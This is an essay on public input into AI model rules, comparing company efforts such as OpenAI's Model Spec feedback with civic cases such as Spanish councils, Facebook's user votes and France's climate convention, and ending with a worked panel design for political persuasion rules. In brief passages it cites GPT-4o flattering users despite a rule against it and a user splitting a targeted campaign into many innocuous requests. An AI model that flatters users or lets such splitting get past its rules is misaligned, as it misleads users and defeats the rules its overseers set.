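In March 2026 OpenAI listed public feedback as one of several things that usually lead to changes in the Spec, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies, and new capabilities and products. It also said it was investing in collective alignment to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

The October 2026 rewrite left that arrangement in place. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI promises to keep improving the text as it learns from research, use and feedback. According to Constantin, it is also asking the public where they disagree with the new version's balance. This request invites comments from people who already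 follow AI closely, so it is likely to reach a narrower group than the 2025 study did.

The rewrite changed far more than the clarification about political content had. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts. He found that OpenAI had kept the instructions to love humanity and be curious but made them less prominent, so they no longer had their own sections. It had also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. OpenAI said it made the changes because its models are growing more capable and need judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

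The substance of the clarification about political content probably remains in the new Spec. Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority, and neither Constantin nor Newsroom America reports a reversal on political content. The new text also keeps objectivity as a strong default, in line with what participants favored in 2025. On the tax question, the model shouldn't take a side merely because the user would probably like to hear it.

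## What organizers do with the results, and whether people accept them

The people who ranked answers for OpenAI couldn't make the company adopt the ones they favored. Residents in a city's consultation are often in the same position, because the council decides afterwards which of their proposals to carry out. If residents vote for shade trees in the park, the city may plant them, plant half of them somewhere else, or still not have decided by the next election. Finding out which of these usually happens is slow, because the result may be years away and cities rarely keep good records of it.

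### The fate of 611 proposals in Spain

Much of the research on participation follows famous cases such as Porto Alegre, which probably gives too favorable a picture. In *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes*, Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016) tried to follow more ordinary ones. They started from lists of several hundred processes that local governments in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between the elections of 2007 and 2011. They sorted these by region, size of town, experience with participation and type of process, then picked at random within the categories wherever they had a choice. The final sample was 39 processes in 25 municipalities, including participatory budgets, strategic plans, permanent advisory councils and one-off consultations. They took at most 20 proposals from each process, for a total of 611.

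In 2014 the team tried to find out what had happened to each proposal. The proposals were scattered across reports, council minutes and spreadsheets, and in one case the team had to reconstruct the list from interviews. They conducted 162 interviews with officials, politicians from both government and opposition, and participants, and also read press reports and participants' blogs. They left out any proposal on which two key informants contradicted each other, and ended up with reliable information on what happened to 555 proposals.

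In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues report that local governments had fully implemented 36% of these proposals, implemented about 32% partly or in altered form, and dropped about 32%. A council's promise to act didn't count as implementation, so this measure is stricter than the "government action" in vTaiwan's record. Altered proposals included a facility built in a different part of town and an activity proposed for weekdays but run only at weekends. In 32 of the 39 processes, the government fully implemented some proposals but not all.

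The researchers then estimated how a proposal's chances varied with its features and those of the process, holding the others constant.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Has outside funding | 49% | 21% |
| Has no outside funding | 31% | 36% |
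| Governing politicians and civil servants both support it | 46% | 20% |
| Only one group supports it, or neither | 17% | 50% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 19% |
| Comes from another kind of process | 30% | 36% |

A proposal's disadvantages compound in the statistical model. Challenging existing policy multiplies the odds of full implementation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 0.41, and going from no cost to high cost multiplies them by about 0.23. If a free proposal that fits existing policy had a 50% chance of full implementation (odds of 1), an otherwise identical proposal that was expensive and challenged existing policy would have odds of 1 × 0.41 × 0.23 = 0.094, or a chance of about 9%.

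Proposals also had a better chance of full implementation if the organizer had used facilitators, outside consultants and good briefing information (45%) than if it had used none of them (24%). A council that spends money on a process is probably more serious about it from the start, so hiring a facilitator wouldn't necessarily get a proposal implemented if officials dislike it. Participatory budgets probably did well because the council had already set the money aside and residents often oversaw the work. The town's size, its income, its previous experience with participation and the ideology of its governing party made no measurable difference.

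These figures probably make local government look better than it is. The worst-run processes leave no documents, so they were less likely to get into the sample, and many of the informants were officials describing their own record. Interviewees also supplied most of the judgments about whether a proposal was challenging, when they already knew what had happened to it. Most of the proposals were small. Above all, the study tracks what happened to proposals but does not show that participation caused it. Font and colleagues think that many of the successful proposals would have gone ahead anyway.

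A council can be justified in adopting only some ideas, since it has good reason to hesitate over an expensive one, but residents can reasonably expect it to explain its choices.

### Missing answers and a new government in Madrid

According to the news site Democracy Technologies, the participatory budget was the only part of Decide Madrid, the city's participation site, with an established way to monitor results. People who used the site's other features didn't learn whether the city had considered their proposals or why it had rejected them. The city also used the site to consult residents on redesigning Gran Vía, a central street, and Plaza de España, a main square, but neither finished project fully reflected what they had asked for.

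After a conservative government took office in 2019, the city discarded even budget projects that had won approval under the previous government, 182 in total, and halved the budget for future rounds. The number of new proposals on the site fell considerably. Discarding the projects may have alienated people, but the city had also stopped putting much effort into the site, and proposals had attracted little support for years.

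Madrid's experience seems to conflict with the Spanish study's finding that the governing party's ideology didn't matter, but both may be true. A party of any ideology may carry out the results of a process it set up itself, while Madrid's new government inherited commitments that its opponents had made. The more slowly a city carries out winning projects, the more of them are left unfinished when the government changes, and in 2019 Madrid was still studying more than half of its winning projects.

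### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, after an outcry over new terms of use, Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on its governing documents. The result would be binding on the company if more than 30% of active users voted. Later changes would go to a vote only if they drew enough comments, which DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) puts at 7,000 substantive comments. Facebook kept control over the timing and rollout of products.

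| Vote | People voting | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 of 200 million users | 74% for the company's new documents | Waived the threshold and accepted the result |
| June 2012 | 342,632 of more than 900 million | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted its changes anyway |
| December 2012 | 668,872 of more than 1 billion | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted its changes anyway, including an end to voting |

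Turnout in 2009 was 0.32%, about a hundredth of the required 30%, but the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook would treat the result as valid. eWeek's *Facebook Releases Results of Governance Vote* adds that the company was considering a lower threshold for future votes. The threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when the company cited low turnout as the reason that year's vote was only advisory, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Voters sided with Facebook in 2009 and opposed it in 2012, so the company applied the threshold only when the vote went against it.

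An Austrian law student, Max Schrems, triggered the June vote by leading a campaign that produced the necessary comments. Schaeffer (2012), in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, argues that Facebook designed the vote to fail. The company notified only the roughly 2 million people who followed its governance page. Voters had to compare two long documents, one of them 37,000 characters, without a summary of the differences.

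The next vote suggests that better publicity wouldn't have been enough. In December, Facebook told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, and turnout roughly doubled but stayed under 0.07%. Reaching 30% would have taken about 450 times as many voters. Schaeffer had proposed putting the ballot at the top of every user's profile, which might have raised turnout much further. Still, few cities get 30% of residents to vote on a budget, even though projects like playgrounds interest people more than a privacy policy does.

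In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook's communications chief gave two reasons for ending voting. The system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, because 7,000 comments triggered a vote, and the company was now publicly traded and answerable to regulators. The first complaint is fair, since a campaign can easily supply that many comments, but Facebook could have changed the trigger and kept the vote.

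The comments did have some effect. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), the company says the comments led it to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. It gives some of the credit to discussions with regulators, who could have forced changes, so it's hard to know how much the users achieved by themselves.

### A promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

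France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had far fewer participants, but President Emmanuel Macron promised them much more. He said he would pass on their proposals "sans filtre" (unfiltered). The government chose 150 people by lottery and asked them how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals.

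According to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), Macron promised only to submit the most fully developed proposals to a referendum, to parliament or to direct regulation. Parliament could still amend or reject whatever it received. *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that Macron committed himself to 146 of the 149 proposals and refused the other three.

| Count | Implemented as written | Altered or partial | Not implemented |
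|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone 4 | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The first count comes from the climate consultancy Carbone 4, which analyzed the climate law that followed and thought the outcome fell far short of expectations. The second comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which covered several more years of government action and concluded that the convention had achieved more than people generally assume. The two groups probably also defined "partial" differently. A category that covers most of the proposals can include both those the government adjusted slightly and those it gutted.

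The government chose selectively, much as the Spanish councils did. Averchenkova and colleagues found that it preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and that it responded more to detailed ones. The convention wanted ecocide, the large-scale destruction of the environment, to be made a crime, but the government offered a lesser offense. A source at the environment ministry told Natura Sciences that the government had been open about such disagreements. The government also abandoned a planned referendum, according to Verfassungsblog, which notes that some critics had never accepted the convention as a legitimate body.

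At their last meeting, members of the French citizens' panel gave the government's response 2.5 out of 10 for its chances of meeting the emissions target, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. Parliament hadn't yet passed the law, so they were judging the bill rather than its results.

By the later count, France acted in some form on 71% of the convention's proposals, and the Spanish councils acted on 68% of theirs. The comparison is loose, because a national climate measure is much harder to carry out than a new footpath. But it suggests that the members were angry less because the record was unusually poor than because of what they had been told to expect. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it can't keep.

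### Do the losers accept the result?

The hardest test of legitimacy, in the survey sense, is whether the people who lose still accept the outcome. Aarau's budget vote provides some evidence. Pournaras and colleagues defined winners and losers in several ways, one of which counted everyone who had supported the rejected wild bees' paradise project as a loser. They also asked people whether they were satisfied, whether they accepted the outcome, and whether it represented what they wanted. Losers were more likely than winners to prefer the Method of Equal Shares to the greedy rule and to find it fairer. Even people who didn't accept the outcome tended to shift toward seeing Equal Shares as fairer.

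Most of these losing voters probably supported another project that won, though. Every voter had to support at least three of the 33 projects, and 17 projects won. If a supporter of the bee project had picked two others at random, the chance that both lost would have been 15/32 × 14/31, or about 21%. So at least about 79% of such supporters would have backed a winning project. Aarau's survey shows that people can accept losing a favorite project when they win others. It provides little evidence about how people would react to losing a vote with a single winner, such as the one on the chatbot's default answer about tax policy.

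Some voters moved the other way, from Equal Shares to the greedy rule. They tended to be mistrustful and dissatisfied, to have supported the bee project, and to have got little of what they voted for. The researchers attribute this switch to a lack of democratic values, and the switch to Equal Shares to altruism and a willingness to compromise. A simpler reading is that people like a rule less when it gives them less. The researchers call their explanation causal, but it rests on a model that predicts people's preferences from their traits and can't show which came first.

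Nobody in Aarau experienced a result under the greedy rule. The nearest comparison is Zurich, which used that rule in 2021. Seven projects there each lost by one to four votes. Pournaras and colleagues think these narrow losses caused dissatisfaction, but they had no data on Zurich's individual voters. If similar towns used different rules and asked voters the same questions afterwards, it would be clearer whether the counting rule changes how people react to losing.

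It is also unclear whether taking part makes a loss easier to accept. People who vote differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups in Aarau wouldn't show whether voting itself made the difference. A researcher would need to invite some residents at random and compare how invited and uninvited residents react to the same unwelcome result.

The French members' marks and the complaints in Madrid are consistent with the idea that unmet promises reduce trust, but neither is a comparison of people's trust before and after. The French members had also given up many weekends to the convention, so the wider public may have cared much less than they did about what happened to its proposals.

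### Does taking part make people vote more?

*Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023) measured what participants did later instead of what they said. It linked people who had voted in New York City's participatory budget to their state voter records, then compared them with similar voters in council districts that had no participatory budget. It used coarsened exact matching, which sorts traits such as age into broad bands and compares only people who fall into the same bands on every trait.

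Budget participants were 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote in regular elections. The effect was larger among young people, Black voters, people with lower incomes or less education, and people in the racial minority in their neighborhood. Several of these groups usually have the lowest turnout. Signal Cleveland's *Issue 38 debaters used the same study to prove points* reports that the effect was strongest in local elections, at about 22 points for Black voters and 15 for white voters.

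The matching makes this good evidence, but it accounts only for traits in the data. Someone who turns out for a little-known vote on park benches may already be getting more interested in local politics than a neighbor of the same age and race. The study also covered only registered voters, and its researchers told Signal Cleveland that the effect might differ in other cities.

The effect on a whole city would be small unless many more people took part. If 2% of a district's voters take part and each becomes 8.4 points more likely to vote, turnout rises by 0.02 × 8.4, or about 0.17 points. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation* reports that turnout in Prague's local elections rose by 3 points in districts that introduced participatory budgeting, compared with those that didn't. Even if every participant went from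 not voting to voting, at least 3% of the electorate would have had to take part to produce that rise. Either participation in Prague was higher than 2%, the budgets also affected people who didn't take part, or the districts differed in other ways.

People can vote more without accepting the results. A resident whose project lost might vote in the next council election out of new enthusiasm, or to remove the councillor.

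### Influence or cover

Critics have long suspected that organizers consult people to win approval for what they were going to do anyway. In AI this is sometimes called participation-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. In 2009, researchers quoted in IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* called Facebook's first vote "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism.

Font and colleagues describe two versions of the charge. In one, authorities act only on proposals that fit their existing policies. In the other, they may change policy, but only in a direction that powerful politicians and officials already want. The Spanish results partly support both, since challenging existing policy and lacking official support each reduced a proposal's chances.

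High approval ratings don't answer this charge. The critics' complaint is precisely that if people accept a decision because of a consultation that couldn't have changed it, its legitimacy has risen in the sense that surveys measure but not in the sense that political theorists use.

A better defense is evidence that the organizer did something it otherwise wouldn't have done. In Spain, proposals without the full support of politicians and civil servants still had a 17% chance of full implementation. In France, Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of the convention's proposals had been outside the established political debate, so the members helped set the agenda even where the government later weakened their ideas. In New York, research described by NYU Steinhardt found that council members' spending priorities shifted after they adopted participatory budgeting.

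The New York evidence also shows how limited such a shift can be. *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending* points out that the money comes from council members, who keep basic control of it and typically offer about $1 million per district. A budget of that size favors small projects, and a politician looking for votes might also spread small projects around a district. None of the money moves from richer districts to poorer ones. Residents can therefore have a real say over which school gets new bathrooms but none over how the city divides its capital budget.

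Advisory input can also constrain an organizer by leaving a public record. The French government was free to weaken the ecocide proposal, but the 150 people who had written the original were ready to talk to reporters about any changes. This works only if outsiders can compare what participants asked for with what the organizer did.

### When the organizer is an AI company

OpenAI's handling of its 2025 study looks much like the Spanish pattern, since the company adopted a change that matched what it already intended and refused or put off more demanding ones. Even counting the single public principle that Anthropic has reported using, there are far too few decisions for a statistical comparison, and a careful company might have made the same choices on the merits. OpenAI also explained its refusals, while many people got no explanation from Madrid.

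AI companies have more room to interpret the input than a city does. The members of the French convention wrote their own proposals, so they could see when the government had changed one. In OpenAI's study, the company inferred rules from participants' rankings, so a participant who dislikes a rule has no earlier text to compare it with and would have trouble proving the company wrong.

Organizers can also keep the most important decisions from the public by choosing what to ask. Facebook let users vote on its documents but not on its products. An AI company could likewise ask the public about the wording of its model's rules while deciding alone how to train the model, when to release it and how much weight each reward gets. Those decisions matter because rewards can outweigh a written rule, as they did in the GPT-4o update.

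A company has good reasons to keep a veto, since participants may be unrepresentative and a popular rule may be dangerous or illegal. Cities also turn down illegal projects. But voters can remove a council, while a chatbot's users can only complain, hope a regulator steps in, or switch to a competitor. Switching is probably easier than leaving Facebook was in 2012, when a user's friends were all on the site. But switching doesn't help people affected by a chatbot they don't use, such as a voter who receives political messages that someone else generated with it.

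OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the French government's mistake of promising to adopt whatever the public said. Their participants had less reason to feel betrayed, but also no commitment to hold the companies to. Facebook did make a commitment, and its users could at least point out that 88% of voters had rejected the changes it went on to make.

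## Designing public input for model objectives

In a budget vote, residents choose what the city will build, but a rule for a model applies to requests that nobody has seen yet. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with judges and borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that people who regulate the future don't know what will happen and don't fully know what they want until it does. A panel that approves the rule "The model may write campaign material" may never have imagined a user who wants a different letter for each of 10,000 neighbors. Courts handle this problem by clarifying what a rule means as they decide cases.

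Agenda control matters even more for models than for cities, because the examples people see largely determine what they think they are approving. Much of the evidence on budget ballots doesn't apply to models, because rules don't have prices the way projects on a budget ballot do.

### Which lessons from cities survive

A city's voters are roughly the people who will live with the result, and a census describes them. But a persuasive letter written by a chatbot can affect someone who has never used one and lives in another country. Organizers of public input on a model's objectives must therefore make a political choice about whose views the sample should represent before they can calculate turnout skew.

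Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when it burdens third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Political persuasion fits all three conditions much better than a chatbot's sense of humor does. Earlier research found that AI could shift attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior too.

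Public proposals for a model's objectives may conflict with rights or safety, just as some proposals to cities are illegal. Madrid's single transport ticket showed that an organizer should settle the limits before people vote, and this applies to AI companies too. But a city's lawyers can usually determine whether the council may build a skate ramp, while a model's safety limits depend partly on the company's own judgment, so the company could expand the limits after the vote to exclude a result it dislikes.

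It is also harder to check whether AI developers have acted on the public's input. *Participatory AI* (2025) points out that developers shape a model's behavior indirectly, through training data, feedback and prompts, so people also need a say in the standard for judging that behavior. A researcher in Spain could check whether a town had built a footpath, but the equivalent check for a model is a set of tests, and whoever writes them has some control over what they find.

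### Why not leave it to elected governments?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that broad public participation in AI decisions is largely redundant because democracies already have institutions for governing technology. Participation also takes time and money, which the most disadvantaged people have the least of. Himmelreich would rather make the existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

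*Democratising AI* (2023) accepts that using existing institutions requires little new infrastructure, but notes that they can get stuck in political disputes and can influence only decisions made within democratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues call government action crucial but not sufficient. Companies know more about their models than governments do and can act faster, and some governments are undemocratic.

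Leaving a question to government can also mean leaving it to experts. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* examines the technical standards, voluntary codes and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) under the European Union's AI Act, which help determine the values that AI systems follow but are not inherently democratic.

In the United States, a law on political persuasion would also face a free-speech challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that courts are unlikely to give language models their own speech rights, but that opponents of regulation will probably compare the models' outputs to corporate political spending, which the courts protect. A company that sets its own model's defaults doesn't face this obstacle, because the First Amendment restricts the government.

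These replies show that governments leave gaps, but not that a company has the right to fill them, even with the public's help. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that publishing a constitution doesn't make a company accountable to the people it affects. He also complains that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution never mentions the company's own 2023 experiment.

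Abiri's best example is the US Department of Defense's demand in February 2026 for unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's constitution played no part, because it doesn't cover models for the military. Abiri thinks such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and a company's panel of citizens would be a poor substitute for any of these.

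*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) defends participation on other grounds, arguing that people are dominated when a system shapes what they can do and they have no power over it in return, even if it works well. Paying participants would partly answer the objection about cost. The paper also cites a laboratory study in which explaining an allocation algorithm didn't make people consider it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80% of groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that this may simply be because people discovered that the result was already good.

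Himmelreich's redundancy argument is convincing where a legislature has already decided the issue. If a law bans undisclosed mass targeting of voters, a company should not ask a panel whether to allow it. But legislation is unlikely to specify how a chatbot should answer every request for a campaign speech. Without public input, the company's staff will often make those decisions.

### How much power, and over what

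Ovadya and colleagues grade processes by how much power the organizer gives up, using rules on AI persuasion as their example.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the company writes the rules |
| L1 | Makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
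| L3 | Writes binding rules, provided they are feasible |
| L4 | Writes binding rules, and starts automatically under set conditions |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run |

They place Anthropic's 2023 experiment at about L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria in advance for merging, changing and rejecting statements. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, although Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

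A process can also reach a high level without giving the public power in practice. By these definitions, Facebook's old voting system was roughly L4, but its 30% turnout threshold left every decision with the company. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a checklist covering the quality of the process, the organizer's ability to hand over power, and public trust. They warn that giving more power to a badly designed process can bind everyone to a bad decision.

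The levels don't cover which decisions to open to public input. Bachmann and colleagues match stages of development to voting problems that theorists already understand. For example, choosing principles for a constitution resembles electing a committee, and choosing the mix of training data resembles dividing a budget among types of source. For numerical thresholds, such as the most bias a system may show before release, they suggest using the median. They also propose checking over time whether a group with a given share of the stakeholders influences at least that share of decisions. The framework is theoretical, and they haven't tried it with real participants.

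Its main practical use is to show what a company has left out. Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz observe that participation often starts only after someone has set a system's key boundaries. For example, a company could give the public binding power over its persuasion rules while deciding alone whether to sell a persuasion tool to political campaigns.

### A worked design for political persuasion

Suppose the company in the imaginary chatbot vote asks how its models should handle requests for political persuasion. It aims for L2, with finished rules and a limited veto. The numbers in this design are illustrative, except for past results.

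| Choice | Finding behind it | Kind of support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish limits and grounds for a veto first | Madrid's voters backed a ticket the city couldn't grant | Field, city | The company may have to adopt rules it dislikes |
| Pay a panel chosen by lottery | Volunteers in Warsaw's budget were mostly graduates | Field, city | Few people can take part |
| Let anyone add cases | Anthropic's participants raised disability, which its staff had missed | Field, AI project | Someone has to screen the cases |
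| Hold discussions before the vote | 53% of voters at a Taipei workshop changed their answer on AI disclosure | Field, small and without a control group | Panelists may stop resembling the public |
| Use a five-point ballot and take the median | Averages reward exaggeration | Argument, with proofs | Strong feelings count no more than weak ones |
| Give votes only to the panel | Organized groups were behind about half of Madrid's winning budget projects | Field, city | Committed outsiders get no vote |
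| Test draft rules on unused cases | Different rules can explain the same rankings in OpenAI's study | Argument | Fewer cases are left for drafting |
| Let the panel send a draft back | People found an allocation fairer when they could change it | Laboratory | Several weeks' delay |
| Test the trained model | GPT-4o flattered users despite a rule against it | Field, AI company | Tests can't cover every request |
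| Answer each rule with reasons | Spanish councils dropped or altered most proposals | Field, local government | Critics get ammunition |
| Fix a review date | Fixed values slowed adaptation in a simulation | Simulation | The company pays for the process again |

The company first announces that its models won't lie about how to vote, impersonate real people or break election law. It may veto a rule only if the rule is illegal, poses a documented safety risk or is technically impossible to implement.

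It then defines the population as all adults in three countries, including people who never use chatbots, and recruits a panel of 400 in each. It balances the panels by age, education, region, party and chatbot use. If 4% of people accept, it must send 30,000 invitations, and paying each member $300 costs $360,000. A short questionnaire for people who decline would give some idea of how they differ from those who accept.

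The margin of error is about 5 points per country at best. The company counts each country separately because pooling equal samples would give a small country as much weight as a large one. The rules apply only in these three countries, and staff still write the rules for people elsewhere. This is unsatisfactory, but more honest than treating the views of three countries as if they represented the world.

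Staff, political parties, election officials and members of the public can all submit cases. A group of 24 panelists, drawn by lot, removes duplicates and picks 60, and the company publishes every rejected case with the reason. If each of the 400 panelists in a country judges 15 cases, each case gets 100 judgments per country, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Doubling the number of cases would cover more situations but raise the margin to about 14 points.

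If anyone could vote, a party could send its supporters to sway the result. But if only panelists could contribute, the company might miss a problem that only campaigners or their targets know about. The company therefore lets anyone submit cases, but only the 1,200 panelists vote. A case gets no extra weight for being submitted 5,000 times, and a group that makes up 1% of the population can expect about 12 panelists, however well it organizes. The company also keeps panelists' names private until after the vote to make lobbying harder. A small group with a strong interest, such as volunteers for a minor party, may reasonably feel shut out.

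The panel holds its discussions online in mixed groups of ten. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that most civic platforms offer improved surveys instead of deliberation, so panelists should be able to propose new answers as well as rate existing ones. The briefing covers the effects of mass use, which OpenAI said its participants hadn't considered. It should include the case for tailored messages, for instance that they could help a poor campaign compete with a rich one.

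Panelists vote in secret before and after the discussion, and a control group of the same size votes twice without discussing. The company uses the panel's second vote but publishes both, so outsiders can see how much discussion changed opinions.

**Ballot and count.** In one case, a user wants a letter urging a named neighbor to support a tax cut, based on her posts about her mortgage. Panelists choose how far the model should go:

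1. Decline.
2. Set out the arguments on both sides.
3. Write a persuasive letter for a general audience.
4. Write one for a group, such as homeowners.
5. Write one for this neighbor, using her posts.

Suppose 10%, 15%, 40%, 20% and 15% of people choose levels 1 through 5. The median is level 3, and it stays there even if everyone at level 4 exaggerates and votes for level 5. The median protects against exaggeration only if everyone prefers levels closer to their favorite. That isn't true of someone who thinks the model should help fully or not at all, and would rather have level 1 than level 3.

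The company also calculates the median for each party's supporters. If one group's median differs from the others by two levels or more, the panel discusses the case again. The group doesn't get a veto, because that would let a minority block decisions, as in the simulations of Community Notes. Without a veto, however, a consistent minority may keep losing. User settings can't solve this, since the neighbor who receives the letter didn't choose the setting.

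**From votes to a rule.** Two teams separately draft a rule from 40 of the cases. People who haven't seen the votes then use each draft to predict the panel's decisions on the other 20. Suppose people predict 16 decisions correctly with the first draft, 12 with the second, and 13 with no draft. The second draft did not improve their predictions. The first seems to help, but a lead of three cases over no draft could easily be luck, so the company might want to hold back more cases for testing. OpenAI reported 80% agreement without this kind of comparison.

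The company keeps the decided cases with the rule, much as courts use precedents. The panel then reads the draft alongside sample answers. If fewer than 70% of the panel, or fewer than half of its members in any country, say the draft expresses what they decided, the teams redraft it.

**Testing the model.** The company trains one model with the rule and one without, then compares their answers. It also sends requests that differ only in the party they support. If a model helps with about 90% of 2,000 requests per party, the margin of error for the difference between parties is about 2 percentage points. Panelists grade some of the answers themselves, because a grading model may share the trained model's faults.

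Tests should cover long sessions as well as single answers, because a user could request 10,000 slightly different letters, each acceptable as a letter to a general audience, and assemble them into a targeted campaign. The remedy may be to limit the account instead of changing the model.

**Response and review.** Within 60 days, the company publishes the panel's text beside the text it adopted and explains every difference. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends public rulebooks, change logs, statements of reasons and an impartial second review with published deadlines. An outside reviewer could provide that review by sending back any veto that doesn't fit the announced grounds. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* adds that the public needs independent information to challenge decisions. But publishing every test prompt would help people evade the rule,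 so the company publishes the results and shows the prompts only to outside researchers.

The rule expires after 18 months unless a new panel renews it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled people whose personal AI assistants keep a running estimate of their values and pull them toward it. If α is the strength of the pull and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its estimate, their equations imply that people fall behind steady social change by

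1 + α / λ

times as much as they would without the assistant. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, they fall three times as far behind. As λ approaches zero, the gap grows without limit. The model concerns personal assistants rather than public rules, so it supports having a review but can't say how often.

Frequent reviews keep a rule current but give organized groups more chances to attack it, especially near an election. The company should therefore schedule the review at least six months from any national election in the three countries. It should also set the date in advance so that it can't wait for favorable public opinion.
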